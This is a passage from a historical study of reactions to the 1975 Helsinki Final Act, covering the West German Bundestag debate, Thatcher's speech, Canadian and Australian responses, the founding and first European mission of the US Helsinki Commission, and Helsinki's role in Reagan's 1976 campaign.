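The German critics also borrowed from the American campaign. Stücklen read out hostile comments from the Western press, and Marx ended with a long passage from Solzhenitsyn's Washington speech. The CDU/CSU said in its motion that key parts of the Final Act served "a worldwide deception about the true security situation". Carstens defended the phrase by pointing to Portugal, where foreign-backed communists were trying to take power, and to the Warsaw Pact's continuing arms build-up. The Final Act did not limit either side's forces.

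### The government's reply and the vote

Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister and leader of the Free Democrats, replied that the Conference had not made the division of Europe permanent and that Germans should not talk as though it had. He read the peaceful change clause more boldly than American officials did. If states could change a frontier by agreement, he said, they could also abolish it. This reading left open both German reunification and a future union of Western Europe. He warned members against suggesting that the peaceful pursuit of unity resembled an assault on a frontier. Marx agreed but answered that Moscow was the one making that connection.

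On Berlin, Genscher relied on a sentence in which the signatories undertake to secure the benefits of the Final Act "throughout Europe". The leaders of the nine members of the European Community had declared on 17 July that this included Berlin. Marx claimed that pressure from the opposition had helped to get the sentence included, and Schmidt called out "Ha, ha!" Genscher later reminded the CDU/CSU that the agreements on trade, consulates and culture its own governments had made with Moscow in 1958 and 1959 had clearly left Berlin out.

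The government could offer no guarantee on the third basket. Genscher promised to judge the results by whether people could visit their relatives, marry and read foreign newspapers. He also asked whether the opposition meant to put off all agreements until communists gave words the same meaning as everyone else. When opponents shouted that everything depended on carrying out the promises, Schmidt asked how that could happen before anyone had signed them. Willy Brandt, his predecessor, said he planned to quote the document whenever it was useful and feared that would be often.

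Schmidt spent much of his speech on the opposition's isolation. The Christian Democratic prime ministers of Italy and Belgium, Aldo Moro and Leo Tindemans, were both going to sign, Moro for the European Community as well as Italy. Schmidt asked how a CDU chancellor would explain to Ford, British prime minister Harold Wilson or French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that they were taking part in a worldwide deception. Alois Mertes of the CDU interrupted that Italy and Belgium had no German or Berlin problem. He was right, and the agreement of other parties did not show that the text was good. But West Germany relied on its allies for the defence of Berlin and any progress towards unity, so a break with them would have damaged the causes the opposition was defending.

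Genscher was most effective when he read out the conditions the last CDU party congress had set for a satisfactory ending and argued that the negotiators had met them all. The conditions included equal rank for human rights and self-determination, no new legal basis for existing frontiers, protection of the four powers' rights, and the inclusion of Berlin. Marx objected only to Genscher's claim that nobody could now call the demand for unity an assault. Genscher also quoted Kai-Uwe von Hassel, a former CDU defence minister, who had praised the document for naming aims that used to be taboo in the East.

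Von Hassel still voted with his party. The CDU/CSU motion lost by 250 votes to 170, and the governing coalition's motion passed by the same margin. Nobody crossed party lines in either vote. Shortly before, Franz Josef Strauss, the leader of the Christian Social Union, had told the government that it should be grateful for the opposition's No, which he said was worth more to it than all its talk of détente. Since Schmidt had the votes to go to Helsinki, the CDU/CSU could record its doubts without facing the consequences of staying away.

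### How the CDU/CSU came to use the Final Act

Within three years the CDU/CSU was doing what Brandt had said he would do. In March 1977 the Bundestag debated a CDU/CSU request for an official report on human rights in Germany and on the treatment of Germans in the communist states of Eastern Europe (Bundestag, 1977). In June 1978 the CDU/CSU moved that parliament regret the outcome of the first review meeting, held in Belgrade. The *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (Bundestag, 1978) calls the meeting a disappointment to people who had hoped for the human rights "solemnly guaranteed" in the Final Act. Stücklen had dismissed the same provisions as non-binding phrases in 1975.

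The party did not announce a change of mind. It could say that it had always doubted Soviet promises and was now showing that Moscow broke them. It could make that complaint only because the Soviet Union had signed. When Helmut Kohl of the CDU became chancellor in October 1982, he kept the eastern treaties, and his diplomats continued to take part in the review meetings.

### Thatcher's speech in Chelsea

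Britain's Conservatives were also in opposition, but they had helped to start the negotiations. Their foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, attended the opening stage in Helsinki in 1973, according to a chronology from King's College London. Labour took office the following year. On 15 July 1975 the Conservatives used their time in the House of Commons to debate the Conference. According to Hansard (1975), the parliamentary record, Reginald Maudling opened the debate for them by welcoming the close cooperation among the nine Community countries.

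Margaret Thatcher, who had become party leader in February, took a harder line on 26 July, a few hours before Ford left Washington. In *Speech to Chelsea Conservative Association (attacking detente)*, Thatcher (1975) said that Soviet forces had grown throughout the decade of détente. By her figures, Moscow was spending 60 percent more than the United States on strategic nuclear weapons and 20 percent more on military research. Western estimates of Soviet spending were rough, but few disputed that it was rising. She quoted a June 1972 speech in which Brezhnev said that peaceful coexistence did not mean relaxing the ideological struggle. She also praised Solzhenitsyn and other dissidents for understanding that only firmness won real concessions.

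"No flood of words emanating from a summit conference will mean anything," she said, unless Soviet leaders backed it with action. She wanted freer movement of people and ideas, which Western negotiators had also sought in the third basket. She did not ask Wilson to stay away from the summit, and she said nothing about frontiers or the Baltic states. Her position was closer to Ford's promise to judge the Conference by its results than to Reagan's flat opposition.

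Wilson gave the Labour government's answer four days later, in *Speech by Harold Wilson (Helsinki, 30 July 1975)*. He told the other leaders that détente meant little if it did not show in people's daily lives, and that Europeans ought to be able to marry, read and travel as they liked. Thatcher had little reason to object to this. She and Wilson disagreed mainly about how far to trust Moscow and how much to spend on defence, and she accused Labour of withdrawing the Royal Navy from the Mediterranean at the worst possible moment.

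The speech had no effect on the signing, but it helped Thatcher, who had little experience of foreign affairs. The Spectator (1975), a conservative weekly, called it the strongest breath of common sense in a British foreign policy speech for years. She spoke on the subject again in Kensington in January 1976 and in Dorking that summer. Grigg (1976), in *The voice from Dorking*, teased her about the "Russian bogey theme" and for choosing comfortable places to raise it, but gave her great credit for raising it.

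### Canada and Australia

Canada had émigré communities similar to those in the United States, and its Ukrainian community was far larger in proportion to the population. The 1971 census counted about 580,000 people of Ukrainian origin among fewer than 22 million Canadians. Like their American counterparts, Baltic and Ukrainian organisations in Canada feared that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's signature would lend respectability to Soviet rule.

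The Canadian government could tell Baltic Canadians that the Final Act did not change its policy on the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Canada accepted that the Soviet Union controlled the three countries in fact but did not recognise the annexation in law, and it kept to this policy until they regained their independence in 1991. The government could not say anything similar to Ukrainian Canadians, because Canada had never treated Ukraine as an occupied state. It could offer them help for separated families, an issue on which Canadian diplomats had been especially active in Geneva. Like the Hungarians and Poles who met Ford, Ukrainians who wanted an independent country were not satisfied by a legal disclaimer.

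Australia did not take part in the Conference, but in mid-1974 Gough Whitlam's Labor government had already recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states as lawful, the step Baltic Americans suspected Kissinger of planning. The government did not announce the decision, which came out after the Australian ambassador in Moscow officially visited the region. Baltic Australians protested, and the opposition promised to undo the decision. Malcolm Fraser's conservative coalition won the election of December 1975 and withdrew the recognition within days.

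Baltic Americans had little evidence that Ford would give up non-recognition, but the Australian case gave them reason to fear it, since a democratic government had done so quietly and without a vote in parliament. Whitlam's government had accepted the Soviet title to the three countries, and its successor had to revoke that decision. Canada and the United States had nothing to revoke after signing the Final Act, because signing it did not recognize the Soviet title.

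### Why most Western Europeans supported it

Most Western European parties had no territorial claim at stake and had wanted the Conference for years, and their governments had written much of the text. Genscher said that when one of the nine Community members had an essential interest, the other eight had made it their own. On the day of the Bundestag debate, the French foreign minister said that the West had got everything it wanted. For a European party, rejecting the Final Act meant rejecting the first major foreign policy that the Community had carried out together. American critics, by contrast, could treat the document as a European project that Kissinger himself had never valued.

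The eastern treaties explain part of the German government's support. *A State of Peace in Europe* (Hakkarainen, 2011) shows that Bonn at first used its agreement to attend the Conference as leverage to obtain those treaties, and only later came to value what it could achieve there. By 1975 Bonn had already made its most painful concessions on frontiers. But the treaties cannot explain why parties quarrelled less in some countries than in others, because the strongest parliamentary opposition arose in West Germany, which had signed them. The CDU/CSU saw the Final Act as a continuation of a policy it had already fought.

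Millions of West Germans had relatives in the East, so a small improvement in travel rules mattered more to them than to most Americans. *Wandel durch Annäherung und Grenzen des Wandels 1973 bis 1975*, a German study of these years, cites an official East German complaint that growing numbers of visitors and telephone calls left East Germany more exposed to Western ideas than other socialist states were. Yet Marx and Stücklen used the same families as evidence that Moscow's allies did not keep their word.

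Both sides could cite a deal made in Helsinki a week later. Schmidt and the Polish leader, Edward Gierek, agreed that Poland would let about 120,000 ethnic Germans emigrate over four years. West Germany would lend Poland a billion marks on easy terms and pay a further 1.3 billion to settle pension claims. Contact between the two governments had brought a large, measurable benefit, but Bonn had to pay for it separately, which suggests that the promises in the third basket would not have been enough to secure it.

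Diaspora votes explain less of the opposition than they seem to. Canada had such voters too, but nothing like the American uproar. West Germany had a comparable group, the millions of Germans expelled from Eastern Europe after 1945, and the president of their federation, Herbert Czaja, was among the 170 who voted against signing. Organised groups like these could supply arguments and letters, but they needed prominent politicians to take up their cause, as Jackson and Reagan did in the United States.

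Political institutions made a greater difference. The Bundestag's foreign affairs committee had discussed the Conference in ten sessions since the 1972 election. Opposition members had visited the negotiators in Geneva, knew the text well and could claim credit for parts of it. Their defeat in the vote on 25 July settled whether Schmidt would sign. American opponents knew far less about the talks and had no such vote.

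The timing of elections also prolonged the argument in the United States. Trudeau had won a majority in July 1974 and did not have to face voters for years. Schmidt faced an election in October 1976, but his party supported him on the Final Act. Before the general election, Ford had to win his party's nomination in primaries that began in February 1976, and Reagan could use Helsinki against him there among the Republicans who liked it least.

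## Congress creates the Helsinki Commission, August 1975 to November 1976

In July 1975, critics of the Final Act complained that nobody could make Moscow keep its promises. Within a year, Congress had created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, to record whether Moscow was keeping them. Many of the organisations that had opposed Ford's trip supported the commission. Two Republican legislators had proposed it, and the Republican administration tried to talk Congress out of it.

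### Fenwick's visit and Case's bill

Millicent Fenwick of New Jersey had won her first term in the House in November 1974, at age 64. About a week after the signing in Helsinki, she visited the Soviet Union and met people who wanted to emigrate and could not. One was Lelia Ruitburd. Police had seized her husband and son at Yalta airport for allegedly conspiring to leave. Fenwick later compared the trip to coming upon a car accident and hearing the victims, after having only read about accidents. Lentz tells the story on the Commission's website, drawing on Amy Shapiro's biography of Fenwick.

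On 9 September 1975 Fenwick introduced H.R. 9466, a bill to establish a commission to monitor how the signatories carried out the Final Act. Ninety-six House members eventually sponsored identical bills, according to the House committee's report, which is included in *S. 2679* (1976), the White House file that Ford's staff assembled when the bill reached him.

In a 2019 overview, the Helsinki Commission's staff write that members of Congress wanted an agency to defend the "Helsinki Monitors", the Soviet citizens who reported on their government's compliance. This became a motive, but it cannot have been the original one, because the physicist Yuri Orlov and his colleagues founded the first such group in Moscow in May 1976, eight months after Fenwick introduced her bill.

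Senator Clifford Case, also of New Jersey and a senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a version of Fenwick's bill as S. 2679 on 17 November 1975. The Soviet government had just refused to let Andrei Sakharov travel to Oslo to collect that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then became the country's best-known defender of human rights. Case quoted a *Washington Post* editorial which said that the Kremlin was "defaulting on its Helsinki pledge" of free movement and freedom of belief. He also mentioned obstacles to family reunions, the harassment of Jews and dissidents, and Moscow's angry response to an American proposal at the United Nations that all governments release their political prisoners.

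Case conceded that a formal procedure would not necessarily make Moscow comply, but he thought it would at least let Americans measure compliance and draw international attention to violations. He expected the State and Defense Departments to watch the subjects that interested them, but said that human rights too often seemed a secondary concern to the executive branch. He pointed out that a recent grain deal had made the Soviet Union an increasingly important customer for American products, but his bill, unlike the Jackson-Vanik amendment, did not make trade depend on Soviet conduct.

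On 2 December 1975 the House also passed a resolution that Baltic Americans had been requesting since the spring, stating that the Final Act had not changed the US policy of not recognising the annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The resolution came four months too late to influence what Ford said in Helsinki, but it formally supported the assurance he had left out at Andrews Air Force Base.

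### The coalition behind the bill

The House committee listed more than twenty national organisations in favour of a commission. Several had been among the harshest critics of Ford's trip. The list included the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the Polish American Congress, the Lithuanian American Council, the Joint Baltic American Committee and the Hungarian Freedom Fighters' Federation. Lithuanian World Review Radio, which had predicted that nobody could enforce the human rights clauses, now supported a commission to act on them.

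These groups could support the bill without changing their opinion of Moscow. They had said that Soviet leaders would use the principle on frontiers and ignore the rest of the agreement, and a commission would collect evidence of this. They could not undo Ford's signature, but they could try to make the Soviet Union face consequences for breaking the commitments it had signed.

Jewish organisations wanted help for would-be emigrants. The Federation of American Scientists and the Association of American Publishers, also on the list, had colleagues and authors in the East, and neither had been prominent in the July 1975 campaign. The bill therefore attracted both people who thought the Final Act was a mistake and people who thought it was useful.

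The House debate of 17 May 1976 shows the same mixture. Dante Fascell, who had chaired the hearing on the Conference a year earlier, admitted that he had first doubted the wisdom of creating another government body (Congressional Record, *Proceedings and Debates of the 94th Congress, Second Session*, 1976). He said the hearings and his talks with the bill's supporters had convinced him that the commission could help make détente "a two-way street". He thought the Final Act was on balance good for both East and West.

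Joshua Eilberg, a Pennsylvania Democrat, gave the clearest account of how a commission might affect Soviet behaviour. He said that sustained public condemnation from abroad had almost always brought some relaxation, and that arrests and trials increased again once Soviet officials saw the protesters losing interest. He gave no examples. If he was right, occasional protests would achieve little, and paid staff would be needed to keep up the criticism.

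Robert Drinan, a Massachusetts Democrat and Jesuit priest, described what had changed since the signing. Moscow had cut the fee for an exit visa from 400 to 300 roubles, asked for fewer character references and allowed people to appeal against a refusal. But emigrants still had to pay 500 roubles to renounce Soviet citizenship, and in December 1975 the government had banned gifts of money from abroad, which many applicants depended on after losing their jobs. Drinan said that 130,000 requests to leave were still unanswered. Another member put the figure at 140,000, and neither gave a source. Drinan's list was still more useful than a general charge of bad faith, because it separated small improvements from new restrictions.

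Larry Winn, a Kansas Republican, saw a practical advantage in a commission made up mostly of legislators. He agreed with the State Department that it should not treat the Final Act as a treaty, and concluded that Congress was therefore better placed to press for compliance. He also thought the department handled other governments well but lacked the staff to deal with many private people and organisations. A commission could collect dozens or hundreds of individual cases from them.

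Edward Derwinski, the Illinois Republican who had arranged the Baltic visits to the White House, was more concerned with Kissinger. He spoke of "a great deal of what I think is legitimate distrust" of the Secretary of State. He wanted the commission to get full reports from the State Department and to discourage Kissinger from making personal contacts that might go unreported. Derwinski probably did not know that Kissinger had privately given Gromyko assurances about the third basket in February 1975, but that was the kind of contact he worried about.

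William Lehman, a Florida Democrat, wanted to use the Final Act as a test of whether Moscow kept its agreements. If Moscow broke its promises on human rights, he said, Americans would be naive to believe that it was keeping its agreements on nuclear weapons. This inference was weak because the United States could check the missile limits directly by satellite.

Fenwick told the House about Orlov's group, which she thought had perhaps nine members. The police had already picked Orlov up on the street and questioned him for hours. She said the group's members and Congress both hoped the Final Act would be more than "another empty piece of paper".

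### The objections in the House and the votes

Lawrence Fountain, a North Carolina Democrat, supported the bill only because he expected the commission to be temporary. He hoped one year would be enough and was sure two would be. His view conflicted with Eilberg's argument, since a body that reported once and then closed would have let Moscow wait for the protests to fade. The law set no closing date. The House committee said only that the commission's future after the 1977 fiscal year would depend on international events and how well it could do its job.

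John Ashbrook, a conservative Republican from Ohio, opposed the bill. He called American acceptance of the Final Act a blunder and said Congress was making a fuss about something everyone already knew, because communists had never kept a treaty. He also reminded members that they had abolished their own Internal Security Committee, which had investigated communists in the United States. His position was consistent with the complaints of July 1975. If Soviet promises were worthless, there was little point in paying people to record each violation. Fascell answered that publicity would bring world opinion to bear on violators, so the commission had a purpose even if its findings surprised nobody in Washington.

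The Foreign Relations Committee had approved Case's bill in April without dissent, and the Senate passed it on 5 May. Fascell brought a revised version to the House floor under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by 240 votes to 95, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *House Adopts Bill to Monitor Helsinki Agreement Compliance*, and would have failed if 17 supporters had voted the other way. On 21 May the Senate accepted the House version, so the two chambers did not need a conference to settle their differences.

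### What the law let Congress do

Ford signed the bill on 3 June 1976. *Public Law 94-304* (1976) gave the Commission fifteen members: six from the House, six from the Senate, and one each from the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce. The Speaker of the House would choose the chairman from the House members, and the president would appoint the three executive members.

The House committee hoped that this mixture would combine the executive's information with the independence of Congress. Legislators had four-fifths of the seats, so they could decide what to investigate and publish even if all three executive members objected. The House also changed the balance between the parties. The Senate's version would have had four Democratic legislators, four Republican legislators and three Ford appointees, who could have joined the Republicans to form a majority of the eleven members. The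 final law gave four of each chamber's six seats to its majority party. Democrats controlled both chambers, so they held eight of the fifteen seats, a majority.

The Commission's first task was to monitor acts by the signatories that showed "compliance with or violation of" the Final Act, with particular attention to cooperation in humanitarian fields, the subject of the third basket. The law did not use the words "human rights", although Lentz quotes the mandate as including them. The omission made little difference in 1976, because the Commission could monitor every part of the Final Act, including the seventh principle, on human rights. It could also examine the conduct of the United States and its allies, and Fascell told the House that it would.

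Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, had amended the bill in committee so that the Commission would also monitor and encourage public and private American programmes that used the Final Act to expand trade and the exchange of people and ideas with the East. Besides collecting complaints, it could ask why a university exchange had no money, for example, or suggest that publishers try to sell more books in Eastern Europe. The amendment also gave members who favoured détente a reason to vote for the bill.

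Pell was also responsible for the semiannual report, in which the president had to give the Commission a detailed survey of other governments' compliance and violations, along with a list of American programmes. American diplomats often preferred to raise such matters privately, but now the administration had to put its judgement in writing. If a report left out a well-known case, the Commission could ask why. Congress was requiring Ford to report on the standard he had set in Helsinki, where he said history would judge the Conference by the promises the signatories kept.

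The Commission could subpoena testimony and documents, and the chairman could issue a subpoena over his own signature. A subpoena was useless against a Soviet official in Moscow, so in practice the power applied to people and papers in the United States, including those of American government departments. It therefore suited Derwinski's purpose better than Fenwick's.

The law authorised $350,000 a year for the Commission, up from $250,000 in the bill the Senate had passed. The Commission could set its employees' pay and hire them outside the usual civil service rules, so it could recruit its own specialists instead of borrowing staff from the State Department, whose work it was supposed to check.

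The Commission could not impose sanctions, withhold trade benefits or conduct negotiations, so it could not force another government to do anything. It could make violations more visible, but Congress was relying on governments and the public to act on what they learned.

### The executive's objections

Robert McCloskey, the State Department's head of congressional relations, had written to both committees on 19 January 1976 to oppose the plan, saying the department was already doing the work. Embassies in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were reporting regularly on compliance, officials in Washington were compiling the results, and the NATO allies were exchanging information. An exchange of notes on 29 September 1975 had provided visas that let American journalists leave the Soviet Union and return. The department had also cited the Final Act when it gave Moscow its latest list of divided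 families. McCloskey doubted that a commission of such "extraordinary composition" could guide American policy or monitor compliance better than the existing committees of Congress.

His case was good on gathering information, since diplomats abroad would always know things that a small staff in Washington did not. But he said nothing about publishing what the embassies learned. The Senate committee accepted that the departments were monitoring governments and replied that the public also needed to see how well those governments were complying, above all on human rights.

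The Office of Management and Budget, which advises presidents on bills, repeated the charge of duplication in a memorandum to Ford on 28 May. It also objected to the Commission's structure, because the Commission would supervise the executive much as a congressional committee does, yet officials from three departments would sit on it and the president would have to report to it. The office noted that the Commission would have its own money, staff and subpoena power, would have no end date, and would be "outside the President's effective control". It warned that the Commission could become a forum for criticising foreign governments and embarrass the United States abroad.

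The budget office had described the Commission's powers accurately, but most supporters wanted such a forum. They thought the administration had been too careful of Soviet feelings, and its refusal to receive Solzhenitsyn was a memorable example. The more serious worry was that Congress and the administration would now tell Moscow different things. Soviet officials might discount what the Secretary of State said if they expected Congress to say something else, or blame the administration for statements it could not control.

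The Justice Department considered whether the law was constitutional. The Constitution generally requires the president to appoint "officers of the United States", but officers of Congress were to appoint twelve of the commission's fifteen members. In January 1976 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* on the Federal Election Commission, some of whose members Congress had chosen. The Court held that a body appointed in that way could not enforce the law but could gather information as a congressional committee does. The department concluded that the Helsinki Commission would only collect information and pass it to Congress, so its members were not officers in the constitutional sense and Congress could appoint them.

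This reasoning protected the Commission because the Commission had little power. If Congress had given it the power to penalize Soviet violations, legislators could not have chosen most of its members.

Justice also thought it "somewhat anomalous" to create an official body to monitor a non-binding declaration when other human rights agreements with a firmer legal basis had none. This was a fair legal point. Case had already given a political answer in November, when he called the Final Act an agreement that Moscow had badly wanted. Brezhnev had publicly praised it as a historic achievement, so accusing him of breaking it was likely to embarrass him more than accusing him of breaking an agreement he had never cared about.

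### Whether Ford signed against Kissinger's advice

The White House file shows that Kissinger's State Department opposed the bill while Congress was considering it. On 26 May 1976, after both chambers had passed it, the department wrote that it still questioned the need for a commission but recommended that Ford approve the bill, or let it become law without his signature, because support in Congress was "overwhelming". The file therefore does not support Lentz's claim that Ford signed the law against the advice of senior foreign policy advisers, including Kissinger.

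By 2 June nobody whose advice is in the file was asking Ford to veto the bill. The Defense Department recommended approval, and so did the budget office, after setting out its complaints. The National Security Council staff, who had advised against the Solzhenitsyn meeting a year earlier, had no objection. The Commerce Department did not object either, and warned that the public might wrongly take a veto as evidence of "a callous Administration attitude" towards human rights.

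Kissinger may have told Ford something different in private, as he had about the Baltic states in April 1975. Without a record of such a conversation, the better account is that he opposed the Commission and that his department dropped its opposition once it had lost. The Helsinki Commission's staff more accurately write that Congress created the body despite the State Department's objections. They believe the department objected to a stronger role for Congress in foreign policy and to giving human rights more weight in relations with Moscow. McCloskey mentioned neither reason in his letter, but the second is consistent with what Kissinger had said privately about the third basket.

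A veto would also have been risky, because the 240 votes in the House were more than the two-thirds needed to override it if members voted the same way again. Ford's staff preferred to get some credit for the law. Max Friedersdorf, who managed relations with Congress, suggested inviting Case and Fenwick to the signing, and both attended. Another aide, David Lissy, wanted advance notice so that he and a colleague could phone people with the news before the public announcement.

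### The study mission of November 1976

The Commission's first big project was a tour of the signatory states. Fascell, now its chairman, wanted to learn how governments were carrying out the Final Act and what they planned for the 1977 review meeting in Belgrade. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies refused to issue visas. Soviet officials had already called the Commission's interest in human rights interference in their internal affairs.

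Kissinger caused the other difficulty by forbidding the three executive members to travel beyond Brussels, the first stop. He did this shortly before the group left on 5 November, three days after Ford lost the presidential election. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the dispute without giving his reasons. The State Department had been cooperating with the Commission's plans since Ford signed the law, so the Commission called the decision "a deeply regrettable policy reversal". It warned that allies and rivals would get "a confusing picture of divided counsel in Washington".

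The dispute exposed a weakness in the Commission's mixed membership. Because the executive members were serving officials, the administration could keep them at home without changing the Commission's funding or powers. The dispute also partly confirmed the budget office's prediction of embarrassment abroad, although the embarrassment came from a public quarrel between two parts of the American government.

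The five legislators on the tour were Fascell, Pell, Fenwick, and the Democratic representatives Jonathan Bingham of New York and Paul Simon of Illinois. The press had announced that they would visit thirteen countries, but the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976) lists eighteen, from Norway to Turkey and including Liechtenstein and the Holy See. The legislators and their aides split up to cover them between 5 and 23 November. Monroe Leigh of the State Department attended only the meetings in Brussels. Mansfield Sprague of Commerce and James Poor of Defense attended those meetings and the group's final session in London. No executive-branch member joined the legislators in the other sixteen countries.

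They met ministers, journalists, businessmen, refugee organisations and recent Soviet exiles. In Bonn they saw Alois Mertes, the Christian Democrat who had interrupted Helmut Schmidt in the Bundestag debate, and in London they saw Reginald Maudling, who had opened the Commons debate for the Conservatives.

### What the legislators heard in Europe

European experts told them almost unanimously that the Final Act had already achieved more than Western governments expected when they signed it. Those expectations had been so low that modest gains were enough to exceed them. Diplomats could now raise subjects that communist governments had previously refused to discuss, such as divided families, the sale of foreign newspapers and the treatment of religious minorities. But government officials claimed significant progress only on family reunification, and only with certain Eastern countries.

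Some officials also thought that the Final Act was restraining communist governments. They described cases where junior officials had warned their superiors that it ruled out a planned action. The legislators were impressed but acknowledged that this effect was extremely hard to document, because it consisted of actions that governments had not taken.

They heard better evidence of the Final Act's effect on people in the East. According to press reports, thousands of East Germans had applied to emigrate and quoted the Act in their applications. Poles had formed a youth committee to monitor compliance and were circulating underground reports. Orlov's group in Moscow now had a counterpart in Kiev. Almost all Soviet dissidents' appeals to the West relied on the Final Act.

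Andrei Sinyavsky, a writer who had spent seven years in Soviet imprisonment for publishing his work abroad, told the legislators in Paris that he had wept when he first read the text because he thought the West was again abandoning people under communist rule. When he read it again, he decided it could help expand freedom in the East, but only if Western governments insisted that it be carried out. Otherwise, he said, his first reading would prove right.

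Other exiles were less hopeful, and several gave details suggesting that emigration had become harder and more dangerous than ever. The legislators found little improvement overall in travel and family contacts, and applicants still faced harassment and economic punishment. Western newspapers and books were hardly easier to find in the East than before August 1975, and some jamming of foreign radio continued. Western businessmen still had trouble getting offices and appointments, and were reluctant to complain for fear of retaliation. But Moscow had begun to issue the journalists' visas it had promised, and Western Europeans valued the notice they now received of military manoeuvres, even though invited observers saw little of the exercises.

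The legislators' findings were limited because they could not enter the countries they most wanted to examine, and they admitted that some of their reports from there were second-hand. Many of the Western officials they met also belonged to governments that had written the Final Act and had an interest in presenting it as a success. But these officials admitted that there had been little progress, and the exiles had no reason to make either side look good.

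The legislators wrote that, except in NATO's political committee, the American voice was "little heard" in European discussions of the Final Act. European governments considered the United States the only country strong enough to speed up progress on the third basket, but they saw little interest from Washington. These findings weakened McCloskey's January claim that the government had taken all appropriate steps. The State Department was collecting information and sharing it with allies, as he had said, but it was not leading a common effort to use it.

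European governments also said little about the Final Act at home. The legislators complained that officials still treated their own cautious optimism about it as "a kind of guilty secret". Many observers who had attacked the text now said they would have been less hostile if they had known more about it in 1975. Snyder later criticized the American government's low-profile strategy for similar reasons. Even diplomats who preferred to work quietly admitted that their position was weaker when nobody at home was complaining.

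Western experts expected Moscow to propose that each state at Belgrade give a bland account of its own good works. If that failed, they thought Moscow would try to change the subject to future conferences on transport, energy and the environment. Western governments agreed that the review meetings should continue, but they had no common strategy. They worried that too many accusations would drive the Soviet side away, but they also wanted detailed evidence of its failures on the record.

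The legislators made fifteen recommendations. They wanted the State Department to help the allies prepare a common approach to the Belgrade meeting, and they wanted the Commission to take part in the American preparations. They asked for more money for exchanges with Eastern Europe and for a way to convert soft Eastern currencies into dollars, so that American publishers could sell there. They also wanted the government to examine its own compliance with the Final Act, including visa laws that kept some foreigners out of the United States. Finally, they recommended asking the Secretary of State to keep protesting to Moscow about the refused visas.

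The legislators' report to the full Commission is dated 2 December 1976. Ford's first semiannual report was due the next day.

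## Helsinki in the 1976 election

Ford was running for president during most of the year in which Congress debated and set up the Helsinki Commission. Ronald Reagan used the Final Act against him in the Republican primaries, and Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, did the same in the autumn. On 6 October 1976 Ford tried to defend it in a televised debate and ended up denying that the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe.

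### Reagan's television address

Reagan entered the race in November 1975 and lost the first five contested primaries. He then concentrated on foreign policy and won North Carolina on 23 March 1976, with help from Senator Jesse Helms. Eight days later he bought half an hour of airtime on NBC.

Near the end of the broadcast, Reagan said that the Soviet army outnumbered the American army by more than two to one and that the Soviets had four times as many tanks. He asked whether this was why Ford had refused to invite Solzhenitsyn to the White House and had gone to Helsinki, "putting our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". He said the United States had given away the freedom of millions of people, which "was not ours to give" (Reagan 1976, *Text of Governor Ronald Reagan's Nationwide Television Address*).

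Some accounts, including Snyder's, place Reagan's remark about the stamp among the reactions to Ford's trip in the summer of 1975, but the dated text is from 31 March 1976, eight months after the signing. Reagan may have tried the line on earlier audiences. His best-documented statement from 1975 is "I'm against it, and I think all Americans should be against it," quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*' *Reagan Cites Soviet Rights Gains but Calls for More*. A Lithuanian radio station in New York had already used the image of a stamp in the spring of 1975, and the *Manchester Union Leader* used it on the day of the signing.

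Ford's staff had a rebuttal of about thirty pages ready the next day. On Helsinki, they wrote that Ford had joined all the Western allies and a representative of the Pope in signing a document that contained Soviet commitments on human rights and self-determination. They quoted Ford's statement of 25 July 1975 on the Baltic states. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the Act allowed borders to change when this matched the wishes of the peoples concerned. The clause on peaceful change requires agreement between governments.

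On weapons, the staff answered that the United States had more than twice as many missile warheads as the Soviet Union and that about half the Soviet army was on the Chinese border. Both sides chose figures that suited them. The staff had a stronger rebuttal to Reagan's claim that Kissinger had described his job as negotiating "the most acceptable second-best position available". They called the quotation a fabrication. It came from Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, who said he had heard something like it in a private conversation. Kissinger denied saying it.

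Reagan devoted two sentences of a nineteen-page speech to Helsinki. The first twelve pages were mostly about inflation, welfare and the size of government, and he said more about the Panama Canal, which Ford was negotiating to hand over, than about the Final Act. He used Helsinki as one example to support a general charge that the United States had become weak and that its leaders had accepted this.

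### What Sonnenfeldt told the ambassadors

Reagan also cited a more recent example, telling viewers that a State Department official, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, believed the captive nations should give up any claim to sovereignty and "simply become a part of the Soviet Union". Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's counsellor, had warned in April 1975 that the Conference would unite ethnic groups against the administration.

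Sonnenfeldt had spoken to American ambassadors at a closed meeting in London on 14 December 1975. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of European Chiefs of Mission Conference* (1975), he began by saying that nobody could prevent the Soviet Union's rise as a world power and that the West could only influence how Moscow used its power. He said the Soviets had failed to win any loyalty in Eastern Europe in thirty years. They had almost no genuine friends there, except possibly in Bulgaria, and held the region together by military force.

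He considered this dangerous because an "unnatural relationship" based on force might sooner or later explode and cause a third world war. He argued that American policy should therefore encourage a gradual change that would make Eastern Europe's ties with Moscow "organic". In his next sentence, he said the policy should be "the Finlandization of Eastern Europe".

Finland was a democracy with a market economy, but it avoided offending Moscow in its foreign policy. People in the West usually used "Finlandization" to warn of what might happen to West Germany or Norway. For Poland or Hungary, Finland's position would have been a great improvement. Richard Davies, the ambassador in Warsaw, told the meeting that he would like to see other countries in that position in perhaps thirty or forty years. He said Eastern Europeans resented "being told to be communists" more than their security relationship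 with Moscow. Another ambassador objected that the word "Finlandization" was unfair to Finnish democracy. Sonnenfeldt replied that he used it only "in the security of this room".

Sonnenfeldt gave Poland and Hungary as examples of how the process might work. The Poles, he said, had put aside the "romantic political inclinations" that had led them to disaster and were gaining some national identity without provoking Moscow. The Hungarian leader, János Kádár, had been able to try economic experiments partly because the four Soviet divisions in his country reassured the Soviets. Sonnenfeldt admitted that critics would accuse the United States of helping Moscow to keep control, but answered that there was no alternative to influencing how Moscow used its power.

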